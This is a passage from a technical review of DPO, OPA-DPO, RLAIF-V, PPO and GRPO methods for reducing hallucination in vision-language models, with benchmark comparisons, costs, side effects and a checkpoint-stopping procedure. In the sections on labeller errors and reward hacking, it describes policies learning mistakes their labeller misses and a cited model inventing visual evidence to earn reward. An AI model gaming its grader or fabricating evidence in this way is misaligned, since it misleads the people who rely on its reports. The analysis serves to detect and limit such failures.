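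The choice of denominator explains little. Yu, Xu and colleagues report RLAIF-V's rate as both 14.67% and 14.81%, which correspond to 44 hallucinated descriptions out of 300 and out of 297. The total of 297 presumably excludes descriptions that mention no COCO object. OPA-DPO's rates are 14.00% and 14.53%, which implies that the second rate excludes 11 of its descriptions.

Mention-level rates are even harder to compare. Yu, Zhang and colleagues report 27.8% for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, while the other two groups report about 16%. The three groups' response-level figures for that model are almost identical, so they probably counted mentions differently.

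AMBER, which uses no language model as a judge, gives more consistent results for these methods across evaluations. RLAIF-V hallucinated in 16.2% of its descriptions in one evaluation and 15.7% in another, and OPA-DPO in 11.6% and 11.4%. AMBER results can still differ between experiments, however. The starting rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 34.7% in the OPA-DPO experiments and 40.4% in the IRIS experiments.

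The most reliable comparisons between iterative and one-shot methods are those in which a single group ran all the models itself. When the results come from different groups, a gap of less than about five points on Object HalBench is weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

### OPA-DPO: correct once, fine-tune, then train

Earlier one-shot methods had mixed results in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Two of them barely improved LLaVA-1.5-7B. POVID lowered its Object HalBench hallucination rate from 55.67% to 50.67%, and HA-DPO, which pairs the model's answers with corrected versions of them, lowered it to 54.00%. HALVA, which makes its rejected responses by adding errors, reached 41.40%, and MDPO reached 35.70%. All four remained far above RLAIF-V's 16.00%. However, one-shot DPO can do better than these four methods did, so these results alone don't show that iteration is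 needed.

Yang and colleagues blame the source of the chosen responses, which the model would rarely write itself. Their remedy, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), samples from the model only once and has four steps:

1. The original model answers 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the prompt, the model's answer and a reference answer. It rates each sentence for the severity of any hallucination, classifies each error as a failure to read the image or a failure of language, and corrects the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
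3. The model trains on the reference answers and the corrected answers by ordinary fine-tuning, which makes both kinds of answer more probable.
4. The fine-tuned model becomes the reference model for a single stage of DPO.

In the bus-stop description that wrongly says the umbrella is open, GPT-4V would change only "open" to "closed". The model learns to write the corrected description in step 3 and to prefer it to the original in step 4.

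The DPO stage has more terms than the standard loss. It prefers both the reference answer and the corrected answer to the model's own, and gives more weight to sentences that GPT-4V rated as badly hallucinated. To these it adds an image comparison and an anchor, both adapted from MDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPA-DPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

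The image term compares the original photograph with a copy in which 30% of the pixels are masked.

Yang and colleagues tested the model after fine-tuning and again after DPO. They also ran the DPO stage on the original model, without fine-tuning:

| Training | 7B, Object HalBench (%) | 7B, AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) | 13B, Object HalBench (%) | 13B, AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
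|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.67 | 34.7 | 51.00 | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 28.00 | 23.2 | 31.33 | 21.4 |
| DPO stage only | 23.00 | 22.6 | 32.67 | 27.5 |
| Both | 13.00 | 11.6 | 16.33 | 12.8 |

Each stage lowers the rate on its own, and together they bring it to roughly half of what either achieves alone. IRIS similarly got much of its improvement from fine-tuning on human corrections, before any preference training.

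More data also helped. With both stages, going from 2,400 to 4,800 samples reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's Object HalBench rate from 18.67% to 13.00% without another round. Part of the gain from iterative training may therefore come from the prompts it adds.

OPA-DPO falls between the two approaches. It is one-shot in the sense used here because it collects answers once, but the model changes a great deal between sampling and the DPO stage. By then, fine-tuning has already made some of the errors in the rejected responses less common. Sampling again after step 3 would make the method iterative and show directly whether fresh rejected responses improve on 13%.

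### OPA-DPO against RLAIF-V

Yang and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model and RLAIF-V's on ten measures. One of the benchmarks, POPE, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. The team used its adversarial set of 3,000 questions.

| Measure | OPA-DPO | RLAIF-V | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER CHAIR (%) | 2.2 | 3.0 | OPA-DPO |
| AMBER Cover (%) | 47.9 | 50.4 | RLAIF-V |
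| AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) | 11.6 | 16.2 | OPA-DPO |
| AMBER Cog (%) | 0.9 | 1.0 | OPA-DPO |
| MMHal-Bench score | 2.83 | 3.00 | RLAIF-V |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 0.45 | 0.38 | RLAIF-V |
| Object HalBench, response level (%) | 13.00 | 16.00 | OPA-DPO |
| Object HalBench, mention level (%) | 4.25 | 3.70 | RLAIF-V |
| POPE accuracy (%) | 82.60 | 81.57 | OPA-DPO |
| POPE precision (%) | 95.61 | 94.97 | OPA-DPO |

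OPA-DPO does better in six comparisons and worse in four, but most of the gaps are small. The three-point gap on Object HalBench corresponds to nine descriptions, and the 0.07 gap on MMHal-Bench to about seven answers. Either could be due to chance. The clearest difference is on AMBER, where about 46 fewer of OPA-DPO's 1,004 descriptions contained a hallucination, although its descriptions also covered fewer of the objects in the images.

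Yang and colleagues report additional reductions of 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench. These figures make the lead look larger because they are the gaps of 4.6 and 3 percentage points divided by the original model's hallucination rates.

OPA-DPO used 4,800 samples, while RLAIF-V used 16,000. The difference in the number of training updates was larger. OPA-DPO made about 150 updates in fine-tuning and 600 in DPO, while RLAIF-V's four rounds allowed up to 16,000 smaller updates.

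But the sample counts are not directly comparable. Each OPA-DPO sample supplies two chosen responses, one of which GPT-4V wrote with sentence-by-sentence ratings. More importantly, Yang and colleagues took their 4,800 prompts from the RLAIF-V dataset and used its preferred responses, which RLAIF-V's pipeline had already generated and checked, as the reference answers. OPA-DPO therefore shows how much a one-shot method can do with a strong corrector and data from an earlier sampling and labelling effort, but not that 4,800 samples would be enough without them.

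A retest by Yu, Xu and colleagues puts OPA-DPO beside their own two-round method:

| Model | Object HalBench, response level (%) | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) | AMBER Cover (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO 7B | 14.00 | 11.4 | 45.5 | 0.45 |
| Two rounds, 7B | 12.33 | 13.6 | 48.6 | 0.30 |
| OPA-DPO 13B | 16.00 | 12.6 | 48.0 | 0.39 |
| Two rounds, 13B | 11.33 | 12.8 | 47.9 | 0.25 |

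On AMBER, OPA-DPO is slightly ahead at the smaller size and level at the larger one. On MMHal-Bench, the two-round method is ahead by about 14 answers at each size.

HSA-DPO, another one-shot method, fits the same pattern. It trains a detector on feedback from GPT-4 and GPT-4V, then has a second model rewrite the hallucinated sentences. A 13-billion-parameter model trained this way hallucinated in 13.4% of AMBER descriptions, close to the two-round method, but in 48% of MMHal-Bench responses.

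In these comparisons, the best one-shot methods match the iterative ones on descriptions but fall behind on questions. Factors other than the number of rounds could also explain that gap. As noted earlier, the classifier in the two-round method learnt from labels that closely resemble MMHal-Bench's scoring, which could favour the method on that test. RLAIF-V has no such advantage and still did somewhat better than OPA-DPO, but standard DPO on a fixed set of RLAIF-V's pairs did equally well, which suggests that the improvement comes more from the content of the pairs than from repeated rounds.

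SENTINEL beat RLAIF-V on Object HalBench with a single round, which strengthens the case for one-shot DPO on description tasks. Like OPA-DPO, it pairs the model's own errors with closely matched correct text. HA-DPO does this too but barely improved LLaVA-1.5-7B, so such pairs are not enough by themselves. It may also matter how likely the model is to write the correct text before DPO begins. SENTINEL samples that text from the model, and OPA-DPO first fine-tunes the model on it, whereas Yang and colleagues class HA-DPO's corrected answers as off-policy.

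### The price of another round

RLAIF-V's 7-billion-parameter model took 48 hours of data collection and 6 hours of training on eight A100 GPUs, or 432 GPU-hours. Each of the four rounds took an average of 12 hours to collect and label the answers and 1.5 hours to train on them. At the 2 dollars per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the whole run would cost about 860 dollars, or about 215 dollars per round.

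One-shot DPO on an existing dataset is the natural baseline for any new iterative loop, because a team that reuses published preference pairs only has to run the training. The loop has to beat that baseline by enough to justify a collection stage that takes eight times as long as the training.

OPA-DPO replaces most of the GPU time with calls to GPT-4V, one for each of its 4,800 samples. At under 18 cents each, those calls would cost less than RLAIF-V's entire run. This comparison excludes OPA-DPO's own training and the cost of producing the reference answers it borrowed. Unlike RLAIF-V, OPA-DPO also depends on a proprietary model, which matters more to some teams than price.

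The first round usually gives the most improvement for the training time. In Calibrated Self-Rewarding, the first of five rounds produced almost three-quarters of the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement. If RLAIF-V followed the same pattern, its last three rounds would have taken 40 of the 54 hours to produce about a quarter of the gain. Whether the later rounds are worthwhile depends on the errors that remain. Reducing the share of hallucinated descriptions from 17% to 10% is a drop of only 7 points, but it removes about 40% of the hallucinated descriptions that users would still see.

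### Sampling throughout training

Iterative DPO refreshes its data a few times, while other methods do so throughout training. The main three of these other methods differ in how they turn feedback into a model update.

**Online DPO** keeps the DPO loss but shortens each round to one update. For each batch of prompts, the current model writes at least two answers, a labeller picks the better one, and the model is updated before it samples again. The five-line loop at the start would therefore run thousands of times. The reference model usually stays fixed, because resetting it after every update would keep it so close to the current model that the penalty for moving away from it would have almost no effect.

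**PPO** needs a numerical reward instead of a preference. The model writes an answer, a reward model scores it, and a second network, the value model, predicts the score that the model could expect at each point in the text. The advantage $A_t$ of a token measures how much better the result was than predicted. PPO then maximises:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,m,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,m,y_{<t})}$$

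Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the answer, and $\epsilon$ is a small number, often 0.2. Suppose that model gave the word "closed" a probability of 0.50 and the word's advantage is positive. Once training raises the probability to 0.60, the ratio $\rho_t$ is 1.2, and raising it further does not increase the objective until the model samples again. The clip lets PPO reuse a batch for a few updates without moving the model far based on old samples. DPO has a weight that shrinks as the margin grows, but no such cut-off.

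**GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) removes the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ receives the same advantage, and the update uses a clipped ratio like PPO's.

The labelling schemes described earlier could supply the rewards. In the bus-stop example, the three answers contained zero, one and two false claims, so a claim counter would score them 0, −1 and −2. These scores have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.82, which gives advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. GRPO would reinforce the answer without errors, suppress the one with the imaginary dog, and neither reinforce nor suppress the one with the open umbrella.

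When a labeller only ranks responses, sampling new ones doesn't prevent training from reinforcing errors. If the error-free answer were removed from the group, the remaining scores of −1 and −2 would become advantages of 1 and −1. GRPO would then reinforce the description with the open umbrella, just as DPO would if that description were the chosen response.

A reward of 1 for a clean answer and 0 for any other avoids this. If all the answers in a group contain a hallucination, or all are clean, they receive the same reward and their advantages are zero. GRPO then gets no training signal from the same prompts that Yu, Xu and colleagues filter out, and with both methods fewer prompts remain useful as the model improves.

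With such a reward, GRPO also changes which answers it weights most as training proceeds. If one answer in five is free of hallucinations, that answer has an advantage of 2 and each of the others has −0.5. If four in five are free of hallucinations, each of those has 0.5 and the hallucinated one has −2. Training therefore mostly promotes rare good answers early on and mostly suppresses rare bad ones later. DPO takes one answer of each kind and initially weights both equally, regardless of the other answers in the group.

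The suppression becomes a risk when the labeller flags correct answers as wrong. If all five answers are correct but the labeller flags one, that answer receives the −2.

### What continuous sampling costs

Figures from Yu, Zhang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how long training would take with new feedback at every update. RLAIF-V makes four passes over each pair, while online DPO would use each pair once and so need four times as many pairs for the same amount of training. If pairs were collected at the same speed, collection would take 192 hours instead of 48, and the full run about 198 hours instead of 54.

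That estimate assumes that the model learns no more from a fresh pair than from a fourth pass over an old one. If fresh pairs are more useful, online DPO could stop sooner.

Online training also needs more memory, because the labeller has to stay loaded while the policy generates answers and trains. In an iterative method, the policy can generate all its answers before the labeller is loaded, and the labeller can finish before training begins. The weights of RLAIF-V's 34-billion-parameter labeller take up about 68 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, most of an 80-gigabyte A100. A labeller that counts claims also has to split each answer into claims and check each one with a separate question, which would delay every update in online training. The 7-billion-parameter classifier of Yu, Xu and colleagues would suit online training better, because it processes each answer only once.

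### Evidence from a model trained with PPO

Both Yang and colleagues and Yu, Xu and colleagues retested LLaVA-RLHF, the model that Sun and colleagues trained with PPO. The results for the 7-billion-parameter versions are poor:

| Model and evaluator | Object HalBench, response level (%) | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Yang and colleagues | 55.67 | 34.7 | 0.61 |
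| LLaVA-RLHF, Yang and colleagues | 58.00 | 46.6 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Yu, Xu and colleagues | 55.00 | 34.7 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, Yu, Xu and colleagues | 51.33 | 46.6 | 0.68 |

LLaVA-RLHF did worse than LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER and MMHal-Bench, but the two evaluations gave conflicting results on Object HalBench. RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO did far better than either model.

This is weak evidence against PPO, however. Sun and colleagues built on the design of the first LLaVA, not on LLaVA-1.5, so the table doesn't show what PPO changed. Their reward model also learnt from comparisons of whole answers, and PPO with rewards from a claim counter or a hallucination classifier might give quite different results.

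The theoretical case for PPO also has limits. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can't learn chosen responses that the reference model almost never gives, and that PPO avoids this difficulty because it trains on answers from the current policy. PPO does avoid wasting updates on such responses, but it doesn't make them easier to learn, because the policy is rewarded only for answers it samples and it almost never samples these. Fine-tuning on corrections, as in OPA-DPO, can introduce such an answer, whereas more frequent sampling helps only if training on other prompts happens to make the answer more likely.

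The two groups also differ on how PPO and DPO compare in general. Yang and colleagues write that DPO has yet to match PPO's performance, while Yu, Xu and colleagues emphasise that reinforcement learning is often unstable. Both remarks draw mainly on text-only models, as does Tang and colleagues' finding that online methods outperform offline ones. Tang and colleagues' comparison also leaves out iterative DPO, which falls between online and offline methods.

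A fair multimodal test would keep the starting model, prompts, labeller and loss the same and change only the number of updates between rounds of sampling, for example 1, 100 and 4,000. It should also compare results at equal compute, because a method that samples more often will complete fewer updates in the same time. If hallucination fell as far with 4,000 updates between rounds as with 100, a few rounds would give most of the benefit of online training.

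## Side effects of repeated rounds and when to stop

Each round pushes the model towards the answers its labeller scores highly. If the labeller checks only for false claims, the hallucination rate can keep falling while the model describes less of the image, repeats itself or makes mistakes that the labeller misses.

### Leaving out real objects

AMBER's Cover score, the share of annotated objects that a description mentions, fell with three of the leading methods for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

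| Model | Cover (%) | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) | Real objects lost per 100 annotated | False objects removed per 100 annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.6 | 34.7 | | |
| RLAIF-V | 50.4 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Two rounds, Yu, Xu and colleagues | 48.6 | 13.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| OPA-DPO | 47.9 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The last column is an estimate. CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are false, so the number of false objects is roughly the number of real ones times CHAIR/(1 − CHAIR). For every 100 annotated objects, the original model mentions 51.6 real ones and, with a CHAIR of 7.7%, about 4.3 false ones. OPA-DPO mentions 47.9 real ones and about 1.1 false ones. AMBER averages both measures over descriptions, so the arithmetic isn't exact.

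On this estimate, OPA-DPO loses slightly more than one real object for each false one it removes, and RLAIF-V loses less than half of one. Yu, Xu and colleagues measured a Cover of 45.5% when they retested OPA-DPO, which would raise its loss to about two real objects for each false one. More rounds don't necessarily mean more omission, since RLAIF-V ran four rounds and OPA-DPO has a single DPO stage. IRIS also raised Cover slightly over its two rounds.

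A hypothetical caption shows why omitting objects improves the score. A photograph of a bus stop has ten annotated objects, and the model writes: "A woman in a coat holds an umbrella beside a shelter. A bicycle leans against a tree. She has a bag and is standing near a bench." The model has low confidence in both the bag and the bench, and only the bag is actually in the photograph.

| Caption | Objects named | CHAIR (%) | Hal | Cover (%) |
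|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the last sentence | 8 | 12.5 | 1 | 70 |
| Without it | 6 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Dropping the two uncertain objects gives a perfect hallucination score, and only Cover reveals that the bag has gone too.

A labeller that counts false claims has the same bias, because it gives no credit for mentioning real objects. If the model is right about the bag 95% of the time, mentioning it lowers the expected score by 0.05, while leaving it out doesn't change the score. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they mention the bag. If the bag is real, the answers tie and form no pair. If it isn't, the answer without the bag becomes the chosen response. Such pairs can therefore train the model to leave objects out but never to mention them, however reliably it identifies them.

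Comparisons with stronger models can mislead for the same reason. OPA-DPO's 7-billion-parameter model hallucinates in 11.6% of AMBER descriptions and GPT-4V in 30.7%, but GPT-4V covers 67.1% of the annotated objects. Yu, Xu and colleagues say that their 13-billion-parameter model surpasses GPT-4V. Their model has a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench (0.25 against 0.28), but GPT-4V has a higher average score there (3.49 against 3.36) and covers about 19 percentage points more of the annotated objects on AMBER.

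### Answering "yes" less often

Yang and colleagues found that OPA-DPO's models also give fewer "yes" answers on POPE, the benchmark that asks whether an object is in the image. For the 7-billion-parameter model, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) rose from 89.10% to 95.61%, while accuracy fell from 84.93% to 82.60%. Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, so these two figures determine the rest:

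| Out of 3,000 questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | OPA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 1,340 | 1,072 |
| Real objects recognised (of 1,500) | 1,194 | 1,025 |
| Absent objects accepted (of 1,500) | 146 | 47 |

The trained model gives 99 fewer false "yes" answers but misses 169 more real objects. Yang and colleagues write that accuracy rose for positive samples and fell for negative ones, but they appear to have the two reversed.

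Almost all of this change came from fine-tuning, before DPO began. By then, precision was already 95.36% and accuracy 82.53%. Cover, however, rose to 52.8% with fine-tuning, then fell to 47.9% during DPO. A team that monitored only yes/no questions would have missed this loss of detail.

In Yang and colleagues' examples, the original model accepts questions with a false premise, such as a request to describe a girl's outfit in a picture of a basketball, while the trained model points out the problem. They also argue that the details the trained model omits are often not central to the image. That may be true of their examples, but a user who needs a complete description, such as a blind person about to cross a road, could miss something important.

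Coverage can also fall much more than it did for LLaVA-1.5. OPA-DPO cut the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 73.3% to 25.0% for LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which tends to write long, redundant answers, but Cover fell from 72.9% to 61.2%. By the same estimate as before, the model left out about three more real objects for each false one removed. Its shorter answers still did better on questions, raising its MMHal-Bench score from 2.98 to 3.69. Whether the model is better overall depends on whether people want it to describe images or answer questions about them.

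### Answers that repeat without ending

Preference training can also stop a model from finishing its answers. Yang and colleagues counted how often the 7-billion-parameter model, when describing AMBER images, kept repeating a phrase or sentence and never produced the token that ends an answer. This happened in 0.6% of descriptions with the full OPA-DPO loss, 15.7% without its image term, and 6.7% when they removed only the anchor, which keeps the chosen response probable.

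Too much weight on the image term caused the same problem:

| Weight of image term | Answers that repeat without ending (%) | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) | AMBER Cover (%) | Object HalBench, response level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 50.7 | 14.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 12.3 | 46.2 | 14.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 11.1 | 44.3 | 14.67 |
| 1.0 | 20.8 | 9.3 | 43.5 | 9.67 |

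Choosing the weight by the two hallucination rates alone would lead to a weight of 1.0, but at that weight the model fails to finish a fifth of its descriptions. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench is also higher, at 0.59, compared with 0.45 at a weight of 0.2.

Response-level hallucination rates don't reveal repetition loops, because a description counts once whether it mentions a false object once or thirty times. Mention-level rates may reveal them. Without the image term and the anchor, the response-level rate on Object HalBench stayed at 13.00%, but the mention-level rate rose from 4.25% to 9.63%, possibly because some loops contained a false object.

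OPA-DPO runs DPO only once, so these results don't show that repetition grows from round to round. But an iterative method faces an additional risk, because a model that often repeats itself would generate the candidates for the next round.

### How labeller errors build up

Even a fixed labeller can do more harm over several rounds. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 50 are correct, 40 contain errors that the labeller detects and 10 contain errors that it misses. If training removes the 40 and the other answers become proportionally more common, about 83 out of 100 new answers will be correct and 17 will contain errors that the labeller misses. The labeller now detects no hallucinations. The true hallucination rate has fallen from 50% to about 17%, but the share of answers with undetected errors has risen from 10% to about 17%.

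These errors then stop spreading, because the labeller sees no difference between the remaining answers and they form no more pairs. The result is worse if the labeller prefers a particular mistake. Suppose the policy describes a closed umbrella as open 40% of the time, and the labeller, which also misreads the image, prefers "open" in 62% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward advantage of 0.5. With $\beta=1$ and a reference that resets every round, each exact round multiplies the odds of the mistake by $e^{0.5}=1.65$:

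| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open" for a closed umbrella (%) | 40 | 52 | 64 | 75 | 83 |

The mistake spreads because each round starts from a model already trained on the wrong labels from earlier rounds. The labeller is no less accurate in round 4 than in round 1. A fixed reference model would keep the rate at 52%.

A labeller that changes with the policy can add to the problem. IRIS scores answers by their implicit reward, so if the first round wrongly made "open" more probable, the second round's score would favour "open" for that reason alone. RLAIF-V 12B avoids this feedback loop by using a fixed version of its model as the labeller, although any blind spots in that version remain.

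The literature on reward hacking describes similar failures. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), outside evaluators often cannot reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones as a multimodal policy changes, and they give high rewards to flawed answers. In the main example in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earns a high reward for answering a question about a chart correctly but invents the visual evidence for its answer. Both works discuss reinforcement learning rather than iterative DPO.

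Nobody seems to have published measurements of how a labeller's accuracy changes from one round of DPO to the next in multimodal models that answer in text. The nearest evidence is the filter experiment by Yu, Xu and colleagues, in which one unfiltered round undid the earlier progress on MMHal-Bench, but that experiment doesn't show how errors would build up over several rounds.

*BideDPO* (2025) applies iterative DPO to a model that generates images from a text prompt and an additional condition, and uses a vision-language model for scoring. Results improved through the third round and fell slightly in the fourth. The researchers suspect that the model had begun to fit quirks of the automatic data generation and scoring, and that its self-generated data had become too narrow, but a small drop could have other causes.

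### Six rounds of DPO on a different task

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on interpreting language models, in which models were trained to put another model's activations, its internal numerical state, into words. The trained model receives a single vector, taken from the last token of a short text, and tries to reconstruct the text. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, then uses only the reconstruction to answer one question about the text's overall meaning and one about a detail, and grades those answers against the original text.

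In each round, the model writes eight reconstructions of every text. The best and worst form a preference pair if their rewards differ by more than 0.2. The reward combines the two grades with a measure of how well names and numbers match. As in several multimodal methods, each round starts from the previous round's model and uses it as the reference.

Zhao and colleagues ran up to six rounds and selected a checkpoint by its validation performance. These are the results for two of the models, with the score running from 0 to 1:

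| Model and source of activations | Stage | Score | Repetitive outputs (%) | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reading Llama-3.1-8B | Before DPO | 0.389 | 1.5 | 29 |
| | Round 1 | 0.472 | 10.8 | 41 |
| | Round 4 (selected) | 0.624 | 36.6 | 48 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, reading itself | Before DPO | 0.473 | 0.3 | 26 |
| | Round 1 | 0.523 | 30.1 | 39 |
| | Round 4 (selected) | 0.587 | 55.5 | 47 |

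The gains were large in the first few rounds and smaller afterwards. They shrank more gradually than in Calibrated Self-Rewarding, since the first round brought only 35% of the selected Qwen model's gain and 44% of the Mistral model's.

Repetition grew even though the procedure excluded highly repetitive outputs from the chosen responses. In a one-round control experiment on Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses left the share of repetitive outputs at 0.6%, while DPO with the same reward raised it from 0.8% to 4.6%. The model therefore doesn't seem to learn repetition by copying the chosen responses. The repetition probably comes from training the model to make rejected responses less likely, which would fit the finding that OPA-DPO needs an anchor to keep repetition low.

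The later rounds also damaged abilities that the reward rarely tested. On 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, the Llama-3.1-8B version's score for recovering the main complaint rose from 0.38 to 0.51 after four rounds. But its accuracy on the patient's age, within two years, fell from 49% to 27%, and its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as a model that received no information about the patient.

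Qwen3-32B supplied both the training rewards and the main scores, so some of the measured improvement could reflect its grading biases. Its grades had a correlation of 0.88 with those of GPT-4.1-mini over 2,000 answers. This suggests that the grader is generally reliable, but it doesn't rule out grading errors that become common only after several rounds of training on its rewards.

This is indirect evidence for image models, because the model receives a vector from a text and no image. Training here also rewards recovering information, which may encourage longer outputs, whereas a labeller that counts false claims encourages shorter ones. Image models might therefore lose coverage instead of producing longer outputs as these models did. The grader also had the complete original text, a better reference than an image labeller usually has, so labelling errors could be a bigger problem with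 images.

### A stopping procedure

Since the number of useful rounds varies with the model and the labeller, a team has to measure when to stop. The evidence above suggests the following procedure:

1. Before training, set aside two groups of images that supply no training prompts. Use one for validation after every round and keep the other for a single final test.
2. Measure hallucination with a labeller that played no part in training, preferably from a different model family. Have people check a sample of answers as well, because two models can share a blind spot.
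3. On the same answers, record coverage of real objects, average length and the share of answers that repeat without ending. Add some yes/no questions and record how often the model answers "yes".
4. Run general benchmarks, and look at the separate categories as well as the average.
5. Save the model after every round. Set limits on the side effects in advance, then choose the checkpoint with the lowest independent hallucination rate among those within the limits.

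General benchmarks can't replace the third step, because their scores can rise even when a model gets worse in specific ways. MMBench tests general understanding of images. The two-round 7-billion-parameter model of Yu, Xu and colleagues scored 65.48 on its English version, slightly above the original model's 64.37, but lost three points of Cover on AMBER. Similarly, RLAIF-V's overall score on LLaVA-Bench rose from 83.0 to 83.5, while its conversation score fell from 84.1 to 75.8.

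The figures below are invented to show how the procedure works. The limits are a two-point loss of Cover, 1% of answers that repeat without ending, and a one-point loss on the general benchmark:

| Round | Hallucination, training labeller (%) | Hallucination, independent labeller (%) | Cover (%) | Answers that repeat without ending (%) | General benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 52 | 52 | 0 | 64 |
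| 1 | 28 | 32 | 51 | 0 | 64 |
| 2 | 17 | 23 | 50 | 1 | 64 |
| 3 | 10 | 21 | 47 | 3 | 63 |
| 4 | 6 | 22 | 45 | 8 | 61 |

Round 4 is best when judged by the training labeller alone. The rate measured by the independent labeller barely improves after round 2, and the gap between the two labellers grows from 2 points to 16, which suggests that the policy is learning to make errors the training labeller misses. Round 3 has the lowest rate under the independent labeller but exceeds the limits on Cover and repetition, so the team should keep the model from round 2.

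Round 3's two-point lead might be due to chance. With 1,000 validation images, the difference between rates of 23% and 21% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way at the 95% level, and with 300 images it is about 6.6 points. Comparing the two models image by image usually narrows this margin. The chosen checkpoint will also tend to look slightly better than it is, because it was chosen for its validation score. Scoring it on the untouched test images corrects for this.

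Choosing a checkpoint by its validation score works only if the score also measures the side effects. Zhao and colleagues chose their checkpoints this way and still selected a Mistral model that produced repetitive text in more than half its outputs.

If a round breaks one of the limits, the team can return to the last acceptable checkpoint and address the cause before trying again. If coverage has fallen, they can use a labeller that also rewards correct details. If the model has become repetitive, they can strengthen the anchor or change the weight on the image term. If no limit is broken but the independent rate has stopped falling and few prompts still give usable pairs, harder images or a better labeller are more likely to help than another round with the same settings.

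## Video, audio and medical images

The training loop changes little when the input is video, audio or a medical image instead of an everyday photograph. The labelling changes more, because the worst errors are often something other than describing objects that aren't there. For example, a video description can put events in the wrong order, and a radiology report can leave out a tumour.

### Video: judging with a written description

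Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *ISR-DPO*, a method they first called i-SRT, had a 7-billion-parameter video model label its own answers. They began with ordinary DPO on an existing preference dataset, which they count as the first of nine rounds. Each later round has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to each of the same 17,000 video prompts, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. It writes a description of the video, using its description from the previous round as a draft to improve.
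3. It receives the video, the question, the description and both answers, and picks the better answer.
4. DPO trains the model on these choices.

The description is meant to counter two biases. According to Ahn and colleagues, a video model that judges answers relies too much on its knowledge of language and too little on the video, and it rates longer answers more highly. The bias towards length grows over the rounds, because training on long chosen responses makes the next round's answers longer. In one example, the model first explains in a sentence why a video recommends lip gloss over lipstick, but by the ninth round its answer is a paragraph with irrelevant details and assumptions.

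A text summary can also mislead a labeller. Suppose a woman closes her umbrella a minute before her bus arrives, but the summary says only, "A woman with an umbrella waits at a bus stop, then boards a bus." One answer correctly says she closes it before the bus comes. Another says she closes it as she boards, shakes off the rain and finds a seat. The summary contradicts neither answer, and the labeller may prefer the false one because it is longer, sounds plausible and repeats more of the summary. ISR-DPO reduces this risk by giving the judge the video as well as a text description. But the same model wrote the description, so it may have missed the moment when the umbrella closed.

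These are average accuracies over seven sets of video questions:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| After round 1 (existing preference data) | 70.2 |
| After round 5 | 75.7 |
| After round 9 | 77.0 |
| Final model, no description for the judge | 75.6 |
| Final model, new description each round | 75.8 |
| Final model, description from the first round only | 76.2 |

About four-fifths of the gain came from the first four rounds of self-labelling. Using a description added only 1.4 points, so most of the gain came without it.

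The description had a larger effect on the labels. On 100 questions, the judge agreed with human annotators 75% of the time with a description and 59% without one. Random choices would agree half the time, and the margin of error is about ten points, so the judge without a description may have been little better than chance. Surprisingly, training on its choices still raised accuracy by more than five points. The benchmarks may share some of the judge's bias, since they use detailed captions as evidence when grading answers. Longer answers can't explain the full method's advantage, because its answers were shorter than those of the model trained without descriptions. None of these tests measures a hallucination rate.

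### Video: counting missing events

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *video-SALMONN 2*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to describe videos with sound. Their labeller reads only text, but it works from an existing reference caption instead of the model's own summary. GPT-4o splits the reference into short events. For each of two sampled captions, a language model such as GPT-3.5 then counts the events that are missing, wrong or invented:

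$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{missing}+\text{wrong}+\text{invented}}{\text{events in the reference}}$$

The caption with the lower error rate becomes the chosen response, and the procedure drops pairs with similar rates.

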